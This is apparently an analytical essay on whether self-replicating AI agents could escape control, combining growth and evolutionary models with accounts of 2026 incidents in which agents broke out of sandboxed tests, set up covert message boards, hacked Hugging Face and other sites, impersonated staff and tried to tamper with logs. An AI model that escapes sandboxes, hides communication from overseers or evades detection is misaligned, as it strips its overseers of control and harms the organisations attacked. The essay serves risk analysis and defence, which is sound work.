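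In Palisade's experiments, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes. That excludes the time an agent outside the laboratory would need to find a badly protected computer with the right chips, because the agent in the experiments already had the address of one. If copies could still double every hour, a single copy and its descendants would occupy half of the 10,000 machines in about 13 hours, and no public institution would react in time.

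Suppose an agent needs *f* hours to find a candidate machine, spends *c* hours on each attempt and succeeds with probability *p*. On average it creates a new copy every (*f* + *c*)/*p* hours. In a laboratory *f* is zero. With one hour per attempt and the 19% success rate of one of Palisade's models, a new copy appears about every five hours, and the population doubles in less than four hours. If each attempt still takes an hour but finding each candidate takes two days, a new copy appears about every 11 days, and the population doubles in a little over a week.

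Laboratory tests could also underestimate an agent's ability to replicate. Outside a laboratory, an agent could attack many machines at once, and every new copy could help search for more. Real defences would block more attacks and remove more copies, but they would also push the agent towards the worst-protected machines, which might be easier to compromise than the ones in a test.

How fast a disease spreads depends on people's contacts and recovery as well as on the germ. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies this idea to unsafe behaviour that passes from one agent session to another while the model's weights stay the same. The paper compares how fast an affected session passes the behaviour on with how fast affected sessions recover or are isolated. It concludes that researchers have to estimate the resulting reproduction number from actual use rather than from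 a benchmark. Nobody can yet make that estimate for self-copying agents, because there is no confirmed case of a population of them spreading outside a test.

### Minimum sizes and fresh supplies

In the growth model, a single copy can start an outbreak. It could not if the copies needed each other's help. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, also compare additions with losses, but they let the agents cooperate. In each round of attempts, a fraction μ of the agents disappears. A joint attempt to add agents succeeds with probability *p*, and a success adds κ new agents for each existing one. The population grows if *p* is greater than μ/κ. Agents that work alone have the same chance of success however many there are, so their population grows or shrinks regardless of its size. For agents that share what they find, Crawley and Tanaka assume that *p* rises with *N*:

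*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate in a test with *N*₀ agents, and β measures how much adding agents helps. In one example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, β is 0.035 and the population needs a 20% success rate to maintain its size. A group of 16 would die out, but a group of more than about 463 would grow, even though no individual agent is more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who observed in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

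Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. The threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. If defenders removed a quarter more agents in each round, the break-even success rate would rise from 20% to 25%, and the critical population would be about 2,900 by the same formula. The model favours the agents by assuming that they never run short of machines and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one.

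If such a threshold exists, a safety test on a few agents is weak evidence about a large deployment. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16. A threshold would help defenders later, because once they had pushed the population below it, the remaining copies would die out without anyone having to find them all. Segerie assumed instead that an agent only has to survive in one place to spread again. Palisade's chain partly supports him, since each copy in it created the next on its own, but its targets were easy.

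Even if defenders remove copies faster than they spread, they may never finish, because new ones can keep arriving. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that is allowed to copy itself to divide up large tasks. A few copies start spawning outside the permitted environment, and monitoring removes them so quickly that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every such family dies out. The total number of unauthorised copies can still grow without limit if the authorised population keeps expanding and producing more of them. The same reasoning applies when people release agents on purpose. If they start *m* new ones a day and the removal rate *s* is greater than the spread rate *r*, the population settles at about *m*/(*s* − *r*). With five releases a day and removal ahead of spread by 0.3 a day, about 17 copies would be running at any time,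 and eradicating them would depend on stopping the releases.

Cadotte also shows that two policies can each eliminate a population when used alone but let it grow when authorities alternate between them. For example, a crackdown on cloud accounts might make each copy on a rented server create two on hijacked office computers before it disappears, and a crackdown on office computers might do the reverse. Either crackdown would end the outbreak if the authorities kept it up, because the new copies could not reproduce while it lasted. If they switched at the wrong moments, the population would double each time. The example is artificial, but agencies with separate responsibilities could plausibly take turns in this way.

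### Whether surviving copies would evolve

A permanent population of AI copies would not necessarily be a disaster. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that an irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". Computer viruses have circulated for decades, and people live with them. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve "existential" for harm from which humanity could never recover its potential, and argue that people must prevent such harm because nobody can learn from it afterwards. People could still learn from a population of copies that only committed fraud. So the case for treating replication as a grave danger depends on what the copies would become.

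Segerie expected replicating agents to become more dangerous over time. He argued that if an agent can hide and resist shutdown well enough to persist, the copies that survive and multiply will pass on their characteristics, so later generations will be better at surviving. Selection would favour both ability and self-preservation, whatever goal the agent started with. As an example, he mentioned a simulation of evolution in which digital organisms played dead to avoid elimination. Eventually, he argued, the copies would compete with people for energy and space. He gave a 60% probability that replication with full adaptation would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. He did not expect the first such agents to kill anyone, but he was more afraid of the next generation.

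The argument comes largely from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection operates wherever differing systems compete, including artificial ones, and that it usually favors selfishness over altruism towards other species. AI agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people might therefore be more likely to persist than other agents.

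Natural selection needs variation, which exact copying does not produce. But agents can rewrite their notes and instructions, and some could retrain their own weights. They might do this to avoid recognition. Defenders can recognise a known file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and a small change to the weights gives the file a different hash. Such changes would also create the variation that selection acts on.

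Trying to remove copies could then speed up the change. Suppose 1% of copies hide unusually well, defenders remove half of the ordinary copies each week but only a tenth of the hidden ones, and both kinds reproduce equally fast. The ratio of hidden to ordinary copies grows 1.8-fold each week, and after eight weeks most of the surviving copies are hidden ones. Cadotte compares this with antibiotics that kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to cause the next infection. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made the same argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, they concluded that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help systems escape control.

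The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that nearly all selection among AI systems today is breeding. When developers generate variants of a model and keep the best, he argues, people set the standard and control which variants reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. Domesticated animals tend to become more useful to people and less able to live without them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes that people will, at least at first, decide which systems get computing power and therefore which families grow. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich agree with Hendrycks only about superintelligent systems that "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, which they say could put human societies in grave danger.

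Copies that nobody can remove would meet the part of that condition about supervision, though probably not the part about superintelligence. The two sides therefore agree more than they first appear to. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat and disputes only how close it is. They answer that uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable precautions. That question is hard to settle because nobody has agreed on what to measure. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) say that regulators still need a reproducible way to tell when a group of agents has become able to evolve. Cadotte adds that copying alone would not be enough evidence, and that researchers would also have to show that inherited differences affect which agents leave descendants.

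The speed of evolution is another weak point in the argument. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he replied to Segerie, considered evolutionary forces very slow compared with deliberate design. Segerie accepted this and now expected most of the improvement to come from people, because open-source developers would keep finding ways to shrink models and run them on scattered machines, and businesses would pay for better agents. Fugitive copies could use these improvements without evolving. His 60% figure therefore depends less on natural selection and more on whether developers keep publishing capable models.

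### Whether fugitives could keep up with laboratories

Ngo objected more broadly that agents on the run would live at the fringes of society and spend much of their effort avoiding detection. To remain important, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with only a fraction of the computing power. If they grew large enough to spend millions of dollars, they would look like a big criminal organisation and attract as much police attention. He compared worrying about them to worrying about North Korea's weapons while the United States and China raced to build something far more destructive.

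He was much more concerned about the millions of models that people would be running deliberately in the meantime, some of them doing very sensitive work such as designing the next generation of AI. A misaligned model in that position would already have the computing power, access and trust that an escaped model would have to steal. The July 2026 attack fits his view better than Segerie's, since the model behind it ran on OpenAI's computers throughout.

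Ngo's argument depends on the escaped agents having much less computing power than the companies. One reply was that agents good enough at hacking could steal more than any company owns. This seems unlikely for the kind of computing that matters, because most suitable chips are in data centres whose owners would notice someone else using their expensive hardware.

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, accepted most of this and put the chance that Ngo was right overall at about 60%. He worried about what would happen if people decided to slow down AI development to gain time for safety research. Companies would obey, at least in countries that enforced the decision, but escaped agents would go on improving and might overtake them. Greenblatt guessed that powerful escaped agents could make a serious attempt to slow down about 20% less likely to work. That would reduce a 50% chance of success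 to about 40%.

Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could also cut off fugitive agents from resources. He thought the agents might find it easy to commit crimes, but that people could fairly easily stop them from paying for computing power. Greenblatt suspected that cutting them off completely would be considerably harder than a large slowdown, and Hjalmar Wijk, another participant in the discussion, pointed to the many chips that nobody tracks. A slowdown mainly requires the cooperation of a few well-known companies, whereas cutting off the agents requires control over thousands of chip sellers and owners, including some in countries that don't want to take part in the slowdown. Greenblatt therefore seems right that achieving a slowdown would not guarantee success in cutting off the agents. Even so, on his argument, fugitive agents are dangerous mainly because they would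 interfere with a remedy for other dangers, which is a weaker claim than Segerie's.

### Living alongside agents that nobody owns

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy who has advised the White House, thinks prevention is no longer possible. He wrote after the July incident that agents that pay for their own computing and answer to no owner will certainly appear. Some may escape during training or testing, and others will escape during ordinary work. People may also release them deliberately, and Ball says he has met some who intend to, including a few who are wealthy. Training models to behave well would not prevent this, he argues, because nobody can impose it on every AI company. He compares the agents' arrival to that of a new species in an ecosystem, and expects people both to fight them and to look for ways to live with them.

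Ball sees the cost of running a large model as one natural limit on their numbers. He thinks competition for online work would leave many of them with barely enough money to keep running. He expects many to commit crimes because crime might pay better, and he mentions blackmail based on secrets found in public data. He is very unsure how many there will be, since that depends on how profitable independent life is for them and on the laws and institutions people build.

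Ball's prediction rests on the premise that at least one person or company will release such an agent and that no authority can stop all of them. This is plausible, but it implies less than he suggests. Even if some agents are certain to exist, people might still be able to remove any particular population, and how soon they act could still matter. In the growth model, his prediction corresponds to *r* staying above *s* or new releases never stopping. Eradication would then be past the point of no return, but people could still do a good deal to contain the agents, influencing whether 17 or 5,000 were running.

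Ball also suggests that more open-weight models might be desirable, because people could use them to defend themselves, whereas Segerie regarded them as one of the main sources of the danger. Ball's argument works only if release is inevitable. If restrictions could delay capable fugitive agents by several years, publishing the models would give up that time for a defensive benefit that nobody has yet measured.

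### Amodei's botnet

Dario Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet concerns a shorter period and a more visible disaster. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) dates his essay to 12 September 2026, so his 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027. He was writing about what such a swarm would be able to do, so a 2027 without a takeover would not by itself prove him wrong.

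Dario Amodei based his forecast on the July attack. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he argued that a swarm with greater capabilities "but a similar level of misalignment" could have caused catastrophic damage. The forecast therefore assumes that capability will keep rising quickly and that developers will not make their agents much better behaved in the meantime. His call for the industry to slow down rests on the second assumption. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) quotes him as saying that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

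Security specialists disagreed about the forecast. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thought that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify replied that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it has so many different networks and technologies. These views are compatible, since an attack on a few providers could do that much damage without coming close to taking over the whole internet. Much of the disagreement is about the phrase "entire internet", which Amodei did not explain in detail. Greg Notch of Expel went further, calling the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complaining that people who predict one don't show how it would come about.

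Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised a more practical objection. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, but a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company providing it can monitor the swarm and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the chips. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". But it only helps if someone is watching. OpenAI took days to notice the July agents, even though they were running on its own computers, with safeguards deliberately reduced for a test.

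Lee's objection also bears on whether such a botnet would be irreversible. If one company's model directed it and the company shut that model down, the remaining programs could no longer develop new ways to hide. Owners and security companies could then remove them in the usual way, perhaps over months and at great cost. A botnet that could fall back on open-weight models would be harder to end, because some of its agents would keep adapting. A botnet could therefore cost as much as Amodei forecasts without the world passing the point of no return.

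In November 2026, large failures at Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration prompted people to ask whether autonomous AI replication had begun. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible, though Mullin himself was 98% sure the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced the aviation failure to a router installation, while JPMorgan Chase found a software bug and Microsoft found a shortage of network capacity. Officials and the companies reported no evidence of malicious AI activity in any of the failures.

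## Whether anyone would notice

Before people can start removing copies, somebody has to see something odd, recognise that an AI agent is behind it, trace the agent to the computers and people it came from, and tell those who can stop it. The first two steps make up the detection lag, and the last two are the first part of the response lag.

While a model runs on its developer's machines, the developer is best placed to take all of these steps, because it can record every command an agent gives and much of the text the model writes as it reasons. A victim sees only what happens on its own systems, such as strange logins or a flood of requests. A cloud company knows who rents a machine, how busy its chips are and how much data it sends, but usually doesn't look at what customers run on it. A payment firm sees an account that buys computing power, as millions of legitimate accounts do. Government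 agencies can watch some network traffic for signs of an attack, but they rely on owners to tell them about most of what happens on private computers.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an AI system has sustained itself outside a test, so nobody has measured how long people would take to notice. The closest evidence comes from the 2026 incidents in which agents sought access to computers and data they had no permission to use. In the best documented incident, the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, which made the agents far easier to trace than a copy running outside the company's control would be.

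### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that the company never meant to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a server inside the company. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes how agents misused this server for two months before the attack.

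On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on internet files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to make the package server fetch them. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and such notes grew into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the server. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access, but testing continued.

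On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scans for open connections on the research network. Responders traced the scans to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The server broke down under heavy agent activity on 4 July, and responders found the administrator-level break-in the next day. OpenAI rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

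By then, people at OpenAI had noticed something odd, worked out that agents were behind it and traced them to a particular test, but the warning went no further. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

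The agents first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. That afternoon they began to run their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board between 7 and 13 July, 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in.

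OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests involving access rights. Agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems had triggered it, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

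Hugging Face's investigators had meanwhile found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. This was a strong clue, and the two companies might have made the connection even without the 19 July alert.

The detection lag depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI took nine days to connect the first intrusion at Hugging Face with its own agents. It made that connection 12 days after the agents regained internet access on 8 July, 55 days after they first reached the internet through the server, and 73 days after the first attempt to misuse the server. But staff had recognised on 27 June that agents were misusing the server, one day after the agents took control of it. The main failure in June was one of judgement, since staff saw the behaviour, roughly understood it and let the test continue.

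OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that examines agents' actions and reasoning for signs of misconduct. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made that judgement when it already understood the attack, and the alert in June had also reached staff. Agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their work. OpenAI found no case in which this altered the logs its monitors read, but more capable agents might succeed.

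Outsiders have checked only part of this history. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes work at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of what staff knew in May and June, when they had the most time to prevent the attack.

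### How long noticing took in other cases

The table gives a rough comparison with other incidents. "By" marks the latest date on which people could have first noticed the agent, often the day the case was published, so they may have noticed some of these agents earlier.

| Incident | First known act | First notice | Traced to its source | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents misuse a web security service | 6 March | By 23 September | In part, by 23 September | 23 September |
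| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Agents misuse OpenAI's package server | 8 May | About 26 May | By 27 June | By 26 August |
| Agents overload and probe Wikimedia's services | By May | By 5 October | Probable source, by 5 October | 5 October |
| OpenAI's agents use an old German-language wiki | 24 May | By early September | By early September | Early September |
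| Agents try to hack an Australian government website | 20 June | By 23 September | Uncertain | 23 September |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (source) |
| British government tests reach real targets | 25 July | By 5 August | By 5 August | By 5 August |
| Agents probe Epoch AI's website | 20 October | 20 October | 21 October | After 26 October |

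The longest delays ended when somebody went back through old records. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied data from a security service that visits web pages on request. They found about 30,000 visits that agents may have requested between November 2025 and September 2026. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access since at least 6 March, 201 days before the researchers, four of them at the AI research organisation Transluce, published their findings. The agents also tried to hack the University of New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The Australian attempt became public after 95 days. Cable and colleagues link at least some of the activity to agents that others had already traced to OpenAI.

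A week later the group published a similar search of government websites, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). They found two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one on a US Department of Education database and one on Library and Archives Canada. Agents had also probed other sites, including those of the White House, the Department of Justice and several states. The researchers found no sign that the agents had obtained anything that wasn't already public. Much of the evidence came from a Portuguese web archive. Government websites receive crude attacks all the time, so an official who saw one of these attempts would have had little reason to suspect an AI agent.

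In the wiki case, much of the delay seems to have come after OpenAI already knew. Agents used the site as a message board from 24 May to 22 June, and the case became public in early September. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known many months before then. That is an exaggeration, because only about three and a half months passed between 24 May and the disclosure. But if OpenAI did know early, other website owners lost weeks in which they could have checked their own records.

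Anthropic's disclosure concerned tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the tests. The British incident became public much faster. The AI Security Institute's paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, dates the agents' activity to 25–28 July, and it was public by 5 August. Before publishing, the institute notified GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and worked with it to warn the users the agents had contacted.

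The case with the shortest known delay came in October. Trajectory Labs, a research company, was testing whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them to find official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them not to give up. On 20 October about 40 of them began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. Within three hours they sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to an address that Epoch AI had planted for them. Trajectory Labs found the activity in its transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. Epoch AI says in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) that the agents accessed no private data.

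Noticing took about a day in total, but the conditions were unusually good. The agents made more than three requests a second to an organisation that studies AI, and the people running them kept transcripts and contacted the victim. Even so, Trajectory Labs identified Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Epoch AI did not independently verify which models were involved.

### Recognising an agent among ordinary visitors

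A quieter agent can look like many other visitors. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, searched its records after others had disclosed incidents. It reports in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) that agents it believes OpenAI operated had edited its wikis, mostly in practice areas that general readers don't see, and had tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool. The agents had also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May.

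The Foundation stresses how much effort it took to investigate this activity and attribute it to anyone. In 2025 it reported that bots produced 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic, so heavy downloading by more bots was not an obvious warning. It wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify.

Many AI companies give their bots names, which website owners can allow or block. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) explains that such controls miss agents that use an ordinary browser without identifying themselves. It cites figures from DataDome, which sells bot protection and recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents between July and September. In a sample of traffic from Muse, Meta's personal assistant, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and similar infrastructure, and 8.9% went to sensitive pages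 such as logins, payments and forms.

A website owner can therefore no longer treat a form-filling agent in a data centre as a sign of trouble, because it may be shopping for someone. To recognise a rogue agent, the owner has to establish that no person or company is directing it, and the traffic alone may not show that. If legitimate agents had a reliable way to prove whom they work for, investigators could concentrate on those that offered no proof. But criminals would have reasons to fake or steal such proof, and many harmless programs would lack it.

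Agents are even harder to recognize when they use stolen access. In July OpenAI's agents often logged in with credentials that real users had accidentally exposed online. From 9 to 13 July they stored data and attack tools in one customer's account at an outside storage company. The company could have mistaken this for an ordinary customer uploading files. OpenAI identified the account by working backwards from its own evidence.

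The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal said that its platform and the barriers between its customers remained intact. The case shows that agents can use a cloud company's machines without breaching any of the company's own defences. To notice this, a cloud company would have to look for unusual behaviour inside its customers' accounts, and many customers would object on privacy grounds.

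People running a test have a different problem, because they expect to see attacks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an evaluation in which the security company's engineers invented a name for a simulated target, and the name matched a real internet domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the models tried to get into the real domain. Anyone reading the transcripts would have seen an agent attacking a target with the right name, and could easily have missed that the target was somebody else's computer. A test that cannot reach the internet avoids this confusion, provided the agents don't find a way out.

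### Tracing a copy that runs elsewhere

The July investigation depended on records OpenAI controlled. Its staff had preserved the storage of the compromised package server, and they could read what the agents had done in each test. They could also match the credentials in the agents' files with those Hugging Face had replaced. If the same model had been running on computers outside OpenAI, the company's records would have ended when the weights left.

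Other organisations might hold records that could replace some of the missing ones. The owner of a hijacked computer might have logs of connections and commands, but probably not a full record of the model's output. A cloud company could have billing records, addresses and perhaps a copy of the disk. A payment firm could show which accounts paid for which machines. Investigators would have to request these records from several organisations, often in different countries, before they could trace a copy to its parent or descendants.

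Somebody who knows which machine a copy of the model runs on can switch that machine off without knowing where the model came from. But the copy's full history would help them find other copies, and without it they could think the outbreak was over after removing one.

If a developer keeps a model's weights private, it has a good chance of noticing when the model copies itself, because a very large file has to leave the developer's network. After that, the developer may not be able to observe the copy directly. With an open-weight model, the developer has no such opportunity to notice the copying. The agent's download would look like thousands of others, and the developer would have no transcripts from the machine running the copy.

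Some attempts to trace agents from public evidence have already stalled. A 14 October report in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes a possible new kind of agent task, searching five archives of historical newspapers through the same web security service, but lists the model and operator as unknown. Another report from the same day, on agents that tried to get past website restrictions during public benchmark runs, does name the models, including GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.5. Investigators can therefore sometimes, but not reliably, identify models without their developers' help.

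A growing population would be easier to notice than a single copy. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance each day of doing something that somebody finds suspicious. If the number of copies starts at one and doubles daily, they will have run for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255 copy-days by the end of the eighth day. The probability that nobody has noticed any of them by then is 0.99²⁵⁵, or about 8%. The chance that someone has noticed reaches 50% early on the seventh day.

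That would still be late in the earlier example of daily doubling, where investigators who can remove 200 copies a day have to start within 8.3 days. They would have about two days left to recognise the agent, trace the other copies and begin removing them. The first suspicious event might also be just an unpaid bill or a strange login at one company, with nothing to show that about 60 other copies were running elsewhere. If all copies behaved alike, the chances of noticing each one would not be independent. A single well-publicised description could expose most of them at once, or a check that missed one could miss them all.

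### Incidents that nobody has found

All of these delays come from incidents that somebody eventually detected. Cases with very long delays are missing because nobody has found them yet, so the known delays are shorter than delays in general.

The effect can be large. If incidents occur at a steady rate and each undetected one has a constant chance of being found, with an average delay of 12 months, people will have found only about 27% of them after the first eight months. The average delay among those found will be about 2.4 months, one-fifth of the true average. Nobody knows the real detection rate, and a table of known cases cannot rule out a situation like this.

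Retrospective searches, by contrast, may make detection look slower than it would be now. After the July attack, organisations began to search old records for agents, and the incidents they found had long delays because nobody had been looking. People who now know what to look for might notice a similar incident in October much sooner than they would have in May. The rapid detection at Epoch AI is consistent with this, but one noisy case cannot establish a trend.

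Counts of incidents also depend on who is counting. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had collected 44 cases of misconduct by leading companies' agents, including fabricated results, escapes from tests and actions that users did not want. Many of these may not have involved anyone else's computers, so they cannot simply be added to the incidents in the table.

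California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its complaint gives a larger number. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, quotes the complaint as saying that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The state said this was more than OpenAI had publicly disclosed and more than outside researchers had found. The quoted passage does not define losing control. It could include anything from one forbidden web request to an attack on another company, so the figure does not mean there were 80 incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

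The number is also one party's claim in a lawsuit. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, without confirming or disputing the number. If the number is right, OpenAI knew of these cases but failed to tell the public about all of them.

The true total could be higher still, because a company that monitors too little will also undercount. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's allegation that OpenAI tested dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted after the July attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

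There is no confirmed case of an AI system replicating and sustaining itself outside a test, but the same uncertainty affects how strongly this suggests that none exists. It is good evidence if people would almost certainly have found such a system by now, but much weaker evidence if a copy could easily go unnoticed for a year. Most agents in the known incidents either generated a lot of traffic or ran where somebody kept transcripts, and an uncontrolled copy with a modest income might do neither.

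### False alarms

People can also think an AI system is at work when none is, as some did during the computer failures of November 2026. Microsoft's services failed on 12 November, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. Systems at United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase failed on 16 November.

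That evening Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, repeated on Fox News what his contact had told him about superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) describes the theory that programs that write and repair their own code might make changes that spread through older systems and overwhelm them. The theory concerns software that companies had installed themselves, so even if it had been right, it would not have shown that a rogue agent was loose.

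Mullin offered no technical evidence for the theory. By the next day, his remarks had taken it from one anonymous contact to a headline in the business press, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Reports differ on what he said about the evidence against a cyberattack. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that officials were not seeing "footprints" going in or out of the systems, while IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) quotes him as saying that they were.

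The investigations pointed to ordinary faults. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused its outage. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that a contractor had installed the router in the aviation case at a radio facility in Arkansas. The installation overloaded a communications system with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and disrupted 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres. By 18 November, when Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026) covered the failures, the public explanations were largely technical.

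Investigators still hadn't established exactly why the new router caused the overload, and the company that owns its manufacturer said the equipment was working as configured. Such gaps are normal in the first days after a complicated failure. They also allow people to suspect that an AI system contributed, because nobody can quickly prove that none did.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer systems, made a more useful check. According to Mullin, it saw no traffic that suggested a cyberattack and found the failures unrelated. That was good evidence against a coordinated attack, but it would be much weaker evidence against quiet replication, since copies that rented their machines and paid their bills might produce no traffic that looked like an attack.

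Large failures are a poor sign of replication. An agent that needs banks, networks and cloud companies to keep running would usually harm itself by breaking them, though it might do so by accident. Agents may have contributed to the Wikimedia outage in May, which was much smaller than the November failures, but the Foundation did not say so publicly until October. The November failures drew suspicion because of their size, although no evidence connected them to agents.

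Even a fairly accurate method of spotting rogue agents would raise many false alarms if real cases were rare. Suppose a rogue agent causes one in every 1,000 serious outages, and investigators would suspect an agent in 90% of the real cases and 5% of the others. They would suspect an agent in about 51 of every 1,000 outages and be right in only about one. They would need evidence more specific than an outage, such as an unexplained copy of a model's weights or the same unauthorised program on machines with different owners, before asking anyone to shut down a network.

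## Which signs could trigger action

If investigators found a self-sustaining copy, people would have to decide what to do. They could decide after a warning shot had alarmed them, or they could agree beforehand on a trigger, which is a sign that requires a stated action.

After a warning shot, people argue about what the event means while copies may still be spreading, and anyone who would lose money from a shutdown has a reason to favour an innocent explanation. Agreeing on a trigger in advance lets people have that argument before an emergency. They have to settle what counts as the sign, who looks for it, what action follows and how soon, and who may waive it. If anyone in charge can waive it on the day, the trigger will lead to little more than a discussion about whether to act.

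### What a warning needs

For a warning shot to work, people who can act must see it and be able to tell that an AI agent caused it, not a hacker or a faulty router. It must be hard to dismiss as a quirk of one test or the fault of one careless company. It must also be harmful enough to matter to people who have other problems to deal with, and early enough that acting on it still helps.

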